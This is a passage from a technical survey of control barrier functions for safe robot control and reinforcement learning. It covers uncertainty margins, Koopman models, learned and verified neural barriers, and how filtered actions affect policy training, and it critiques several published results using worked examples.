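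Castañeda and colleagues avoid this circularity by testing the safe direction of action while the system is still well inside the safe set. With one action component, their feasibility test compares the size of the action's estimated effect on ḣ, now written |w|, with its uncertainty βσ. For the braking robot at 2 m/s, the model predicts that each additional m/s² of braking raises ḣ by 0.5. If βσ is 0.1, each additional m/s² raises ḣ by at least 0.4, and a strong enough command meets the condition. If βσ is 0.6, braking might lower ḣ. With several components, the test computes the smallest eigenvalue of β²Σ̄ − wwᵀ, where Σ̄ is the part of Σ that belongs to the action. A negative eigenvalue proves that the estimated effect exceeds the uncertainty in at least one direction.

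At each step, the algorithm computes this eigenvalue. While it is clearly negative, the algorithm uses the action computed by the cone program. When it rises to a threshold just below zero, the algorithm instead applies an action in the backup direction and adds the measured response to the data. This reduces the uncertainty in that direction, and the eigenvalue falls again. The algorithm also records ordinary measurements at regular intervals.

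In the simulation, a car starts 100 m behind another car that drives at 14 m/s, and has a target speed of 24 m/s. The gap in metres must be at least 1.8 times the following car's speed in m/s. The car's mass and rolling resistance are uncertain. Since the mass determines how strongly the wheel force acts, this example does contain an error in g. The algorithm starts without data and takes measurements in the backup direction as the car drives, which enlarges the region where it has a reliable response.

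Castañeda and colleagues prove that the car stays in the protected set throughout the trajectory with probability 1 − δ. (The journal version, *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, appeared in 2025.) The proof assumes a barrier that is valid for the true system, a backup direction at the start and, most restrictively, unlimited actions. Brakes that might be 75 percent too weak would pass the eigenvalue test, because braking is certain to help, but only 1 m/s² of deceleration could be relied on. A test far from the obstacle also helps only if the model correctly applies the result to conditions near the obstacle. Testing the brakes on a dry floor reveals little about a wet patch in front of the obstacle.

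### A linear model in more dimensions

Gaussian processes become slow as the data grow, and their discrete-time predictions generally lead to curved safe action sets. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, use a linear model instead. Koopman operator theory describes nonlinear motion as linear motion of a larger set of quantities. For example, the system

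x₁′ = 0.9x₁, x₂′ = 0.8x₂ + x₁² + u

where a prime marks the next step, is nonlinear because of x₁². If we add z = x₁² as a third variable, then z′ = 0.81z, and all three equations are linear. Most systems need infinitely many additional variables for an exact description, so a finite model leaves an error.

Kushwaha and Biron lift the state to a vector z that contains the original coordinates and 32 bump-shaped functions centred on clusters in the data. They fit the model z′ ≈ Az + Bu by regression on 10,000 transitions collected under random actions. They choose a barrier of the form h = c · z + b, so the discrete-time condition is linear in the action and the filter is a quadratic program.

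The margin ρ comes from another 2,000 transitions. For each one, they compute how far the model's prediction of h was off, and they set ρ to the 95th percentile of these errors. The filter then requires

h(Az + Bu) ≥ (1 − γ)h(z) + ρ

with γ = 0.9. If the true error is at most ρ, the real next value of h is at least (1 − γ)h(z), and the usual induction proves invariance. The filter also has a slack variable, and the proof does not cover steps that use it.

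The experiments compared soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained with and without the filter on six simulated tasks. In two CartPole tasks, a cart balancing a pole had to stay within 0.2 m of the centre. A planar quadrotor had to stay above a minimum altitude while hovering or following a path. The two-legged Walker and the running HalfCheetah had a speed limit. Other baselines added a penalty or a Lagrangian multiplier to SAC. The table shows the percentage of steps that violated the constraints, averaged over three random seeds.

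| Task | ρ | Filter | SAC | Lagrangian | Penalty | Return with filter / SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balance | 0.0009 | 0 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 88.6 / 88.5 |
| CartPole, tracking | 0.0009 | 0 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 18.3 | 97.0 / 95.6 |
| Quadrotor, hover | 0.0013 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 195.5 / 196.0 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 170.6 / 195.8 |
| Walker | 0.698 | 37.0 | 77.8 | 3.3 | 13.1 | 2,607 / 3,803 |
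| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 82.8 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 2,290 / 7,741 |

Kushwaha and Biron ran a linear controller based on the exact equations once on each of the first four tasks, and it violated the limits in 16 to 70 percent of steps.

When the quadrotor's barrier function h was altitude alone, it had relative degree two, so thrust had almost no effect on h within a step. Adding a multiple of the vertical speed to h, as a safety index does, increased this effect 40-fold.

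There is reason to doubt the zero violations that Kushwaha and Biron report for CartPole. A cart within 0.2 m of the centre is at most 0.4 m from either limit, but they report minimum barrier values of 1.94 and 1.81, which would fit a limit of roughly 2 m. On the balancing task, the filtered policy also had the same average cost as plain SAC, 9.6, although the table lists no violations for it. On the tracking task, the filter changed only about 0.02 percent of actions by the end. Kushwaha and Biron take this to mean that the policy had learned the constraint, but a barrier that was too loose would have the same effect.

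### Why the filter failed on the running robots

On Walker and HalfCheetah, the minimum barrier value stayed near −7.8 and −18.8 throughout training, so the robots regularly went far beyond the speed limit. Kushwaha and Biron attribute this to contact with the ground. Each footfall changes the speed abruptly, and a linear model with 32 bump functions cannot reproduce this. Using more bump functions did not reduce ρ meaningfully.

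A large ρ makes the condition hard to meet even when the robot is within the speed limit. To hold a constant speed, the robot needs h ≥ 0.1h + ρ, so it has to stay 0.78 below the limit in the Walker task and 1.98 below it in the HalfCheetah task. If the motors cannot slow the robot enough in one step, the filter uses slack to relax the condition.

Kushwaha and Biron describe a second failure, which occurs when a robot is already too fast. The filter fails in this case because its condition is practically impossible to meet. At h = −7.81, the right-hand side of the condition for Walker is −0.78 + 0.70 = −0.08, so h would have to rise almost to zero in a single step. For HalfCheetah, h would have to rise from −18.82 to about −0.10. This explanation agrees with the high slack rates in the paper. Kushwaha and Biron instead conclude that every action satisfies the condition, because the right-hand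 side is negative when h is negative enough. That doesn't follow, because h can still be far below the right-hand side, as it is in both examples.

Changing γ did not help. With γ = 0.7, which is stricter, the filter overrode 85 percent of Walker's actions. The violation rate fell to 6.7 percent, but the return dropped to about 26. With γ = 0.5, the return was 3,405 and the violation rate 84.5 percent. Each of these variants ran with only one seed. All the settings had looked safe after 150,000 steps, because the robot had not yet learned to run fast.

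The violation rates for the two running robots also need checking. For the other methods, the reported cost is exactly 1,000 times the violation rate, expressed as a fraction. With the filter, the costs are 66 and 191, which would correspond to rates of 6.6 and 19.1 percent, but the paper reports 37.0 and 82.8 percent. It doesn't explain the difference.

Kushwaha and Biron propose ρ as a warning sign that designers can compute before training, because the filter worked when ρ was small and failed when it was large. They observed this pattern on only four machines. ρ also has the units of h, which are metres for the cart and metres per second for the runners, so it would be more informative to compare ρ with the largest change in h that an action can cause in one step.

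The 95th percentile also provides no guarantee for a whole run. Conformal prediction can turn the percentile into a probability, but only if new errors follow the same distribution as the calibration errors. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that training breaks this assumption, because the trained policy visits different states than random actions do. Even without this problem, a total risk of 2 percent over 1,000 steps and two barriers allows a risk of only 0.001 percent per check. At that level, conformal prediction with 2,000 calibration samples sets ρ to infinity, so no action can satisfy the condition. Kushwaha and Biron estimate that it would need about 100,000 samples. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) instead uses a learned barrier that takes the action as an input and needs no model while the system runs.

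### Errors in perception

All these margins protect against a wrong prediction of how the state will change, but they rely on an accurate estimate of the current state. If a sensor overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 0.1 m, then h is 0.1 m too high, and even a perfect model of the brakes doesn't correct the error.

A bounded sensor error calls for a margin on the state instead of on ḣ. Suppose the braking robot's measured distance can be wrong by 0.1 m and its measured speed by 0.1 m/s. The filter should act as if the robot were 0.1 m closer and 0.1 m/s faster than measured. At a measured speed of 2 m/s, the stopping distance rises from 0.50 to 0.55 m, so the protected set begins at a measured distance of 1.15 m instead of 1.0 m. A better sensor would reduce this margin, but more driving data would not.

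The two kinds of error can also combine. An observer that relies on a biased speed sensor may attribute the bias to the brakes. In Safety Gym, Zhao and colleagues trained their model only on sensors that measure the robot's own motion, because readings from the simulated lidar that detects hazards were difficult to predict. If the lidar misses an obstacle completely, h contains no term for it, so no margin on the remaining terms can keep the robot away from it.

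## Barrier functions learned by neural networks

Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, h is hard to find. For most machines, nobody can write down a formula as simple as d − 0.5 − v²/8. Sum-of-squares methods need polynomial dynamics, and Hamilton–Jacobi grids become impractical beyond a few state variables. Neural networks are an appealing alternative because they can take almost any shape and accept many inputs, but training enforces the barrier condition only at the states it samples. The result is only a candidate barrier, and checking it at other states can take far more effort than training it.

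### The usual training loss

Let h be a network. The designer collects states labelled safe, states that the user's rule forbids, and states at which the barrier condition should hold. With [z]₊ for the larger of z and 0, training minimises

L = w₁ · average of [ε₁ − h(x)]₊ over the safe states
 + w₂ · average of [ε₂ + h(x)]₊ over the forbidden states
 + w₃ · average of [ε₃ − ḣ(x, u) − a·h(x)]₊ over the third group

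The first term pushes h above a small margin ε₁, and the second pushes it below −ε₂. The third penalises states where h falls faster than the barrier condition allows. The action u in that term can be the best admissible action, the output of a fixed policy or a recorded action. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use the best action. They first train the network to separate safe from forbidden states, then add the third term. They also give extra weight to the forbidden states with the highest h.

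Choosing the safe labels is a problem because the user's rule doesn't supply them. If the designer labels every allowed state safe, the labels include the braking robot at 0.8 m and 2 m/s, which can't avoid breaking the rule. No function can satisfy all three terms there, so training produces a compromise that violates the barrier condition. If the designer labels only resting states safe, the barrier may be valid but protect very little. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So et al., 2023) points out that the ideal labels come from the largest control invariant set, and that computing this set by reachability analysis would already yield a barrier.

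Dropping the first term doesn't help either. Consider a point that moves with ẋ = −x and must stay within 1 m of the origin, and let h = −x² − 0.0001. This function is negative everywhere, so its safe set is empty. With a = 1, the barrier condition requires x² − 0.0001 ≥ 0, which fails only within 1 cm of the origin, or in 1 percent of the allowed states. A hundred random samples all miss that region with a probability of 37 percent, and the loss is then zero if the margins are zero.

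The second term can miss errors in the same way. Suppose h is positive on a strip that covers 0.1 percent of the forbidden states. There is a 37 percent chance that a thousand random samples from those states all miss the strip. If the strip is separate from the rest of the protected set, it does little harm in continuous time, because the robot can't reach it without passing through states where h is negative. If it is attached, the robot can enter the forbidden states while meeting the barrier condition throughout.

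The third term is an average, but a filter's safety depends on the worst state. An average loss of 0.001 could mean a shortfall of 1 m/s in one state out of a thousand. When action limits are tight, the worst states tend to lie in a thin layer near h = 0, which uniform sampling rarely reaches.

### Searching for counterexamples

One remedy is to look for the bad states on purpose. Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, train a safety index in a contest between a critic, which searches for states without a suitable action, and a learner, which repairs the index there. For a user's rule φ₀ of relative degree two, the index has the form

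φ = φ₀ + cφ̇₀ + (N(x) − N(x₀))²

where N is a network and x₀ is a state that the designer knows to be safe, such as standing still far from the obstacle. The square is never negative, so the network can only shrink the protected set, and the loss needs no term for forbidden states. At x₀ the square is zero, so the set can't become empty. For the braking robot, c = 0 and N = v/√8 would give φ = 0.5 − d + v²/8, which describes the largest control invariant set.

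The critic searches for boundary states where even the best action lets φ rise. Since the best action is always at a corner of the admissible set, the critic compares only the corners. It starts with 500 boundary states, half of them random and half from its previous search, and moves each one uphill along the boundary for 20 steps. With c = 0.49 and a constant N, it would move the braking robot's state towards top speed, where φ still rises at 0.04 m/s under full braking. The learner could then raise c or make N depend on speed.

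Training then updates the index on a group of the worst states, because correcting the index at one state can make it fail at another. When Liu and colleagues used one counterexample at a time, training never finished. They also rewarded larger protected sets, which more than tripled the set's volume in one comparison.

The test system was a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum, with ten state variables and four action components. Neither the quadcopter nor the pendulum was allowed to tilt too far. With the learned index, a suitable action existed at 99.00 percent of the sampled boundary states, compared with 78.68 percent for a hand-designed index with tuned parameters. In simulated runs with three different policies, the learned index kept the system inside the protected set 99.0 to 99.6 percent of the time, and the hand-designed one about 80 percent. A model predictive controller,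 which plans ahead at every step, did as well as the learned index but protected only 8 percent of the volume.

These numbers understate the risk of longer operation because each run ended just after the system first reached the boundary. At a failure rate of 0.4 percent per visit, the probability of at least one failure in 100 independent visits would be 33 percent. With more computing time, the critic also found a boundary state where φ rose at a rate of 15.19 even under the best action, so the learned index is not a valid barrier. Liu and colleagues had given up formal guarantees from the outset in return for scale. Their main text gives a training time of about two hours, but their appendix reports an average of 14 hours over five random starts.

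### The worst future margin under a policy

Policy neural barriers avoid both the safe labels and the contest. So and colleagues start with any policy π that keeps the machine safe from at least some states, and train a network to predict how close to a violation that policy will come. Let m(x) be the margin to the user's rule, d − 0.5 for the braking robot, and let

V(x) = the smallest value of m on the trajectory from x under π

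(They use the opposite sign and take the largest value.) The trajectory includes its starting state, so V(x) ≤ m(x), and every state with V ≥ 0 obeys the rule. As the system follows π, less of the trajectory remains. A minimum over fewer states can't be lower, so V never falls. The action π(x) therefore achieves V̇ ≥ 0, which meets the barrier condition V̇ ≥ −α(V) wherever V ≥ 0, for any α. Since π only chooses admissible actions, the safe action set is never empty.

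The argument assumes that V has a gradient, but V may not have one where a different obstacle becomes the nearest danger. So and colleagues show that V solves the relevant differential equation in a generalised sense that allows these kinks, but their definition of a barrier requires a continuously differentiable function.

A backup barrier computes a similar value by simulating the policy at every decision. Here a neural network learns to approximate the value in advance, which avoids those simulations but adds approximation error.

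As with backup barriers, a poor policy protects only a small set. If the braking robot's policy brakes at only 2 m/s², V is −0.3 m at 1.2 m and 2 m/s. But a filter that uses V can brake at up to 4 m/s², and outside the protected set the barrier condition requires it to raise V. With a = 10 and the boundary moved inwards by 5 cm, the filtered robot brakes hard at first, then more gently, and stops about 5 cm before the line. To enlarge the protected set, So and colleagues use the filtered policy as the new π, train a new V and repeat. They prove that the exact V protects at least the states from which π was already safe, but their evidence that the set keeps growing is experimental.

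The network learns V from recorded stretches of motion. On a stretch from x₀ to x_T, V(x₀) must equal the smaller of V(x_T) and the lowest margin along the way. The constant V = −100 also satisfies this equation if no margin is ever that low. To rule it out, So and colleagues add a discount rate λ that gives later margins less weight. The discounted V may fall at a rate of up to λ(m − V), where m is the present margin. With λ = 0.5 per second and a present margin of 0.5 m, V may fall at 0.25 m/s on the boundary (V = 0), where the barrier condition allows no decrease. This is why So and colleagues lower λ to zero during training.

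Even without discounting, the proof fails when the network only approximates V. Take the braking robot with full braking as its policy, and suppose the network outputs V + 0.01 sin(100d). Its error is at most 1 cm, but its slope in d is wrong by up to 1, which at 2 m/s changes the predicted V̇ by up to 2 m/s. On the true boundary, full braking achieves exactly V̇ = 0, so there are states nearby where the learned condition requires more braking than the robot has. A discrete-time filter is less sensitive to this error because it compares values instead of slopes. If each value is wrong by at most 1 cm, the comparison is wrong by at most 2 cm. With γ = 0.2, the policy's action then always passes where the learned barrier is at least 0.1 m, but closer to the boundary it may not.

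Accordingly, So and colleagues make no safety claim for an unverified network. They tested the method on a simulated F-16 jet with 16 state variables and a policy that steered it toward the ground. On the two-dimensional slice they plotted, the learned filter kept the jet safe from a visibly larger region of starting states than the alternatives did. In a second simulation, two quadcopters with 12 state variables in total had to stay within radio range of each other and avoid a moving obstacle. Two rounds of policy improvement brought the share of unsafe starting states close to zero, 90 percent below the next best method. They also flew two real drones around a walking robot. The method needs an accurate model of the dynamics.

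### Certificates that grow with the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes during training and the dynamics may be unknown at the start. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) learn the policy, the dynamics and the barrier together, aiming for no violations at any point in training. Their algorithm fits several dynamics models to the data collected so far and uses the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. It then trains a certificate h for the current policy by searching for states where h ≥ 0 but some plausible next state has h < 0. Next it improves the policy while keeping the certificate valid, explores inside the certified region, and uses the new data to refit the models.

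The loop needs a safe initial policy, though that policy may earn almost no reward. Without data, the models are too uncertain to certify any state. For a braking robot, the initial policy could be to creep along at 0.2 m/s far from the obstacle. Measurements at that speed are of little use for predicting how the robot brakes from 2 m/s, so the certified speeds can only rise gradually as the data improve.

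Luo and Ma report zero training violations on simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state variables, where earlier methods incurred hundreds of violations before reaching decent rewards. Their safety guarantee requires that the true next state lie within the models' predicted range and that the search find the certificate's worst state. They do not prove either condition for their networks.

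*Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Barrier Certificate* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) drops the model. It trains the certificate directly on recorded transitions, and extends the one-step condition to several steps:

h(xₜ₊ₙ) ≥ (1 − γ)ⁿ h(xₜ)

A multi-step loss spreads information about danger faster than a one-step loss. When the robot at 0.8 m and 2 m/s brakes fully, it crosses the line during the second 0.1 s step. A one-step loss has to lower h at the intermediate state before it can lower h at the starting state, whereas a two-step loss connects the starting state directly to the violation. But longer stretches make the estimate depend more on the actions the policy happened to take, so the method combines several lengths.

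Unlike Luo and Ma's method, this approach does not aim to prevent violations during training. It learns the certificate from the policy's own data, including which states are dangerous, and uses a Lagrangian method that enforces the condition only on average. The paper reports near-zero violations by the trained policies. The learned function remains a candidate barrier, fitted mainly to the states that this one policy visits.

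### Barriers that take the action as an input

Even when a certificate h is trained without a model, filtering actions at run time normally requires one to predict how each action will affect h. A state-action barrier Q(x, u) removes this need by directly giving the barrier value that results from taking action u in state x. The filter then picks the action nearest to the proposed one for which Q is high enough. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, by He and colleagues, develops this idea for systems without a known model.

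For the braking robot with steps of 0.1 s, Q can be the value of d − 0.5 − v²/8 one step later. At 1.1 m and 2 m/s it looks like this:

| Action | Next distance | Next speed | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 0.900 m | 2.0 m/s | −0.100 m |
| −1 m/s² | 0.905 m | 1.9 m/s | −0.046 m |
| −2 m/s² | 0.910 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.005 m |
| −4 m/s² | 0.920 m | 1.6 m/s | 0.100 m |

A filter that requires Q ≥ 0 accepts only braking at about 1.9 m/s² or harder. It needs only to query the network, without equations of motion or a simulator. But if the network's values are 5 cm too high, the filter also accepts braking at 1 m/s², and one step later the robot can no longer stop in time.

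The filter has to search over actions, and this search can get stuck in a local optimum if Q is an arbitrary function of u. *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, from the same group, uses a form of Q that keeps the filter a convex quadratic program. The extra input makes the network harder to train and check, because it has to be right for every combination of state and action. For the robot with two state variables and one action component, Q is already a function of three variables.

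### Barriers from demonstrations

Sometimes the designer can't write down the user's rule. Most drivers know when they are following too closely, but few could give a formula for it. Recordings of careful behaviour contain only safe states, so the methods that learn from them differ mainly in how they find unsafe ones. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes earlier methods that label as unsafe either the states just outside the demonstrated region or the states reached by actions the expert would be unlikely to take.

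Their own method uses a reference controller that pursues the task and ignores safety. States that this controller would visit but the expert avoids are presumably unsafe. A first network learns to distinguish the expert's states from those the reference controller visits when filtered by the current barrier. The method then trains the barrier on this network's labels with the usual three-part loss. The new barrier changes the filtered controller, and the cycle repeats.

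This method may label safe states as unsafe if the expert is more careful than necessary. For example, if the expert always slows the braking robot from 1.5 m, no demonstration contains 1.2 m at 2 m/s, and the network may label that state unsafe although the robot could still stop in time. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the result is then too conservative. In four simulated tasks, including a car-like vehicle and a quadrotor, they report better results than two earlier methods and about the same results as with correct labels. However, their experts were barrier filters around the reference controller, which behave as the method assumes, so human demonstrations would be a harder test.

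### Exact checks of ReLU networks

None of these training methods proves that the finished network is a barrier, but a separate program may be able to. Many networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of 0 and their input. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the gradient of h is constant on each piece.

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) exploit this structure in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*. Their program divides the state space into boxes and bounds h on each one to find the boxes that the boundary h = 0 may cross. Within those boxes, it lists the pieces that touch the boundary. On each piece, it solves an optimisation problem to search for a state where no admissible action keeps h from falling. It also checks that no forbidden state has h ≥ 0.

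The edges between pieces need a separate check. One example is the system ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂ with unlimited actions and h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. Near the point (0, 1), h does not fall if u is about −5 or lower where x₁ is positive, and about 5 or higher where x₁ is negative, so each piece passes. At (0, 1) itself, however, either action moves x₁ away from zero while x₂ grows at a rate of 5 regardless of the action, so h falls and the system leaves the set. Zhang and colleagues therefore require, at every such edge, an action that keeps the system on one of the adjoining pieces without lowering h there. They prove that their conditions are necessary and sufficient.

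| State variables | Hidden layers | Pieces at the boundary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 548 | 108 s |
| 2 | 512, 512 | 1,150 | 620 s |
| 3 | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 h |
| 6 | 8, 8, 8 | 270 | 89 s |
| 6 | 32, 32, 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 h |
| 8 | 16 | 37 | 35 s |

With two state variables, even large networks take minutes to verify. With six, going from 8 to 32 units per layer multiplies the time by about 150. General-purpose logic solvers did much worse, running out of time on most of these systems.

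The check is whether any admissible action works, so it doesn't depend on a particular policy. In one example, a solver rejected a barrier for a small aircraft because the aircraft's usual controller let h fall too fast at one state. Zhang and colleagues could still accept the barrier because another action was safe there and a filter would have chosen it. Their proof applies to known control-affine dynamics in continuous time. If the dynamics are nonlinear, so are the optimisation problems, and the solver must find the global optimum of each to prove that no counterexample exists.

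### Linear bounds for smooth networks

Networks with smooth units such as tanh have no linear pieces to list, so Vertovec and colleagues enclose the network between two linear functions on a small region. For instance, on the interval from 0 to 1, tanh lies above the line through its endpoints and below its tangent at 0.5, and these two lines are at most 0.094 apart. Halving the interval and drawing new lines on each half reduces the largest gap to 0.024, about a quarter of its previous size.

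Their program passes such bounds through the network layer by layer. It does the same for the gradient of h, and encloses the dynamics with a linear approximation plus a bound on its error. These give a linear lower bound on the left-hand side of the barrier condition. A linear function on a triangle, or its counterpart in higher dimensions, is lowest at a corner, so if the bound is non-negative at every corner, the condition holds in the entire region. If a matching upper bound shows a violation, the program has found a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the region in two along its longest edge and repeats the check on each part.

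Vertovec and colleagues fully certified six networks for systems with two state variables and a cart-pole with four. The solver dReal could also handle two of the networks, taking 635 and 1,820 seconds, while their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds. The slowest run was for a network with only two layers of 64 units, and it needed three million regions and 36 minutes on a desktop computer with an older graphics card.

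The certificate covers a bounded box of states. For the cart-pole, the box limits the pole's angle to 30 degrees and its angular velocity to 2 radians per second, while the user's rule restricts only the cart's position. The conditions the program checks do not prevent the system from leaving the box through a side where h is still positive. Proving that the cart stays in its range forever would also require showing that h is negative on every side of the box, or that the system can't cross the sides where it isn't.

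### Probabilities over sampled states

Samples can also support a proof over a region, as in the grid check for a safety index, but each sample needs a margin that covers the states around it. For a steep network, either the samples must be very dense or the margin must be so large that little of the protected set remains. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) replaces this margin with one from conformal prediction for barriers learned from demonstrations.

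They train the network, draw N new states from each of the three groups in the loss, and compute by how much each state violates its condition. A high quantile of these numbers becomes the margin for another round of training. Their theorem states that, with confidence 1 − β, the violation at a randomly drawn state exceeds the quantile with a probability of at most ε. If the quantile is the largest of the N values, this requires

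(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β

For ε = 1 percent and β = 0.1 percent, 688 samples are enough, regardless of the number of state variables or the size of the network. The check therefore takes much less computation than a proof over a region.

The guarantee is also much weaker. The 1 percent of states where the condition may fail can all lie in front of the obstacle, and a policy that favors speed will enter them. The theorem applies to states drawn at random from the sampled groups, while a filtered system visits states in sequence, each depending on the last. With ε at one in a million, the same calculation requires 6.9 million samples, and the bound would still not prove invariance.

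Two details weaken the published guarantee further. The theorem is stated with confidence 1 − β for all three groups jointly, but the calculation gives 1 − β for each group separately, so the joint confidence may be as low as 1 − 3β. The quantile is also calculated for the network before retraining. The final network needs a fresh set of states, because the old ones are no longer independent of it after retraining.

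MS and colleagues tested the method on a point mass and a unicycle. With 1,000 training samples, the extra margin raised the unicycle's safety rate from 90.5 to 98.8 percent. With 10,000 samples, the rate was 99.4 percent with the margin and 99.7 percent without it. They simulated 100 trajectories per setting, so 90.5 percent can't be a share of whole trajectories. It may be a share of time steps, in which case the share of trajectories with at least one violation could be much higher than 9.5 percent.

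Researchers have so far trained much larger barrier networks than they can verify. The F-16 barrier has 16 inputs and three layers of 256 units, while the exact check took almost four hours for a network with six inputs and layers of 32 units. The linear bounds of 2025 allow larger networks but have only been used on systems with up to four state variables. Filters for larger systems, such as *FAITH* (2026) for a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom, use learned safety estimates that nobody has verified.

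## Training a policy together with a barrier filter

A barrier filter can protect a policy during training as well as afterward, keeping even the first random trials within the safe set. The action that the policy proposes may then differ from the one that the robot carries out, so the designer has to decide which one the learning algorithm records.

### What the learner records

The braking robot is at d = 1.5 m with v = 2 m/s, and in this example it can also accelerate at up to 4 m/s². With h = d − 0.5 − v²/8 and α(h) = 2h, it must brake at 2 m/s² or harder. The policy proposes u₀ = 0, and the filter changes this to u = −2. The simulator applies u and returns a reward r and the next state x′. The learner can store the transition with the proposed action, as (x, u₀, r, x′), or with the filtered action, as (x, u, r, x′).

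Storing the proposal treats the filter as part of the environment, in which the command 0 makes the robot brake. If the filter depends only on the state and the proposal, this altered environment is still a Markov decision process, so a standard algorithm can train in it unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach safe environment reinforcement learning. In the alternative, safe policy reinforcement learning, the filter is the last stage of the policy, and the learner works with the executed action in the original environment. The paper proves that the optimal value functions of the two approaches coincide under mild assumptions, so the choice affects how well training works but not what the best policy can achieve.

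Mixing the two approaches causes errors. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the parameters θ of a random policy in the direction

A(x, u) · ∇θ log πθ(u | x)

averaged over many samples. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. The formula assumes that u was drawn from πθ. Suppose the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 97.7 percent of them lie above −2, and the filter turns them all into −2. If the learner stores −2 but computes its probability from the distribution of proposals, each of these samples looks like a rare draw from the tail.

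The gradient of the log-probability with respect to this policy's mean μ is u − μ. With stored proposals it averages zero, so an error that raises all advantages equally cancels out. With stored executed actions it averages about −2, so an error of 0.1 in all advantages pushes the mean with a strength of 0.2, towards braking if the advantages are too high and towards acceleration if they are too low. This push is unrelated to the reward. The true distribution of executed actions is not straightforward to use either, because it puts 97.7 percent of its probability on a single value and has no density there.

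Many algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates the expected return Q(x, u) after taking action u. A critic can learn from executed actions, since the stored transition correctly describes the original environment whether the action came from the policy or the filter. But its training target, r + γQ(x′, u′), must then use the filtered next action u′, and its data contain no unsafe actions. Suppose softer braking gets the robot to its goal sooner, so that Q rises as u goes from −4 to −2. The critic has no data above −2 and may extrapolate the trend, rating 0 higher than −2 and 4 higher still. If the algorithm then improves the policy by evaluating unfiltered proposals with this critic, the policy will learn to propose full acceleration, but the robot's behavior won't reveal this while the filter is running.

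### Many proposals, one action

A critic trained on proposals has data above −2, but every proposal between −2 and 4 leads to the same braking, reward and next state, so the true Q is flat over this range. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. With several action components, the proposals that share an executed action lie on a line perpendicular to the boundary of the safe action set, or in a wedge if the executed action is at a corner.

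Aliasing is harmful when the best action lies inside the safe action set. Suppose braking at 3 m/s² would give the highest return. A policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 proposes braking harder than 2 m/s² in 2.3 percent of its trials, and can learn from those. If its mean has drifted to 4, this happens about once in a billion trials, and the robot keeps braking at 2 m/s². However, a critic network rarely reproduces the flat region exactly. It smooths the transition at −2, which may leave a slope nearby that the policy can learn from.

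A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, |u₀ − u|. The penalty for proposing 4 is then three times the penalty for proposing 0, so the policy can learn to move towards −2. A constant penalty for each correction would be the same for both proposals, so it would not favour the smaller correction. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents trained with proportional penalties have often outperformed those trained with constant penalties or none, and that experiments by Bejarano and colleagues with real quadrotors confirmed this.

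For a deterministic policy, this penalty does not change which behaviour is best, because the policy can avoid it by proposing the action the filter would execute. A stochastic policy incurs the penalty even when its mean action is safe, because some of the actions it samples fall outside the safe action set. It therefore tends to keep some distance from the boundary.

### Differentiating through the filter

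When the filter counts as part of the policy, the learner can calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. For a deterministic policy with a critic, the gradient is the average of

∇θ πθ(x) · (∂u/∂u₀)ᵀ · ∇ᵤQ(x, u)

The middle factor is the derivative of the quadratic program's solution. Write the constraints that the solution meets with equality as Au = c, with independent rows in A. The solution then satisfies

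u − u₀ + Aᵀλ = 0 and Au = c

where λ contains one multiplier for each of these constraints. A and c depend only on the state. Differentiating both equations with respect to u₀ and eliminating λ gives

∂u/∂u₀ = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

where I is the identity matrix. If no constraint holds with equality, the derivative is I and the gradient passes through unchanged.

In the machine with two motors and the condition u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1.5, the filter can remove part or all of the proposal's effect on the executed action. Without limits on the motors, raising the first proposal by 0.1 raises the first executed action by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05. Raising both proposals equally changes nothing until the proposals themselves meet the condition. With limits of ±1, the filter turned the proposal (0.9, −0.5) into (1, 0.5), where two constraints hold with equality. The derivative is then zero, so small changes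 to the proposal have no effect. For the braking robot, the derivative is zero for every proposal above −2.

Action aliasing therefore removes part of the gradient, however good the critic is. One remedy adds ½‖u₀ − u‖² to the policy's loss. The gradient of this term with respect to u₀ is u₀ − u, which points in a direction that the filter's derivative removes. Other remedies penalise the constraint violation itself, or take one gradient step for the proposal and another for the executed action. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more harm when they differentiated through the filter than when they treated it as part of the environment. With suitable remedies for both approaches, however, differentiating through the filter performed as well or better in a range of environments. It requires more computation, because every update must differentiate the optimisation problem.

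### RL-CBF: learning from past corrections

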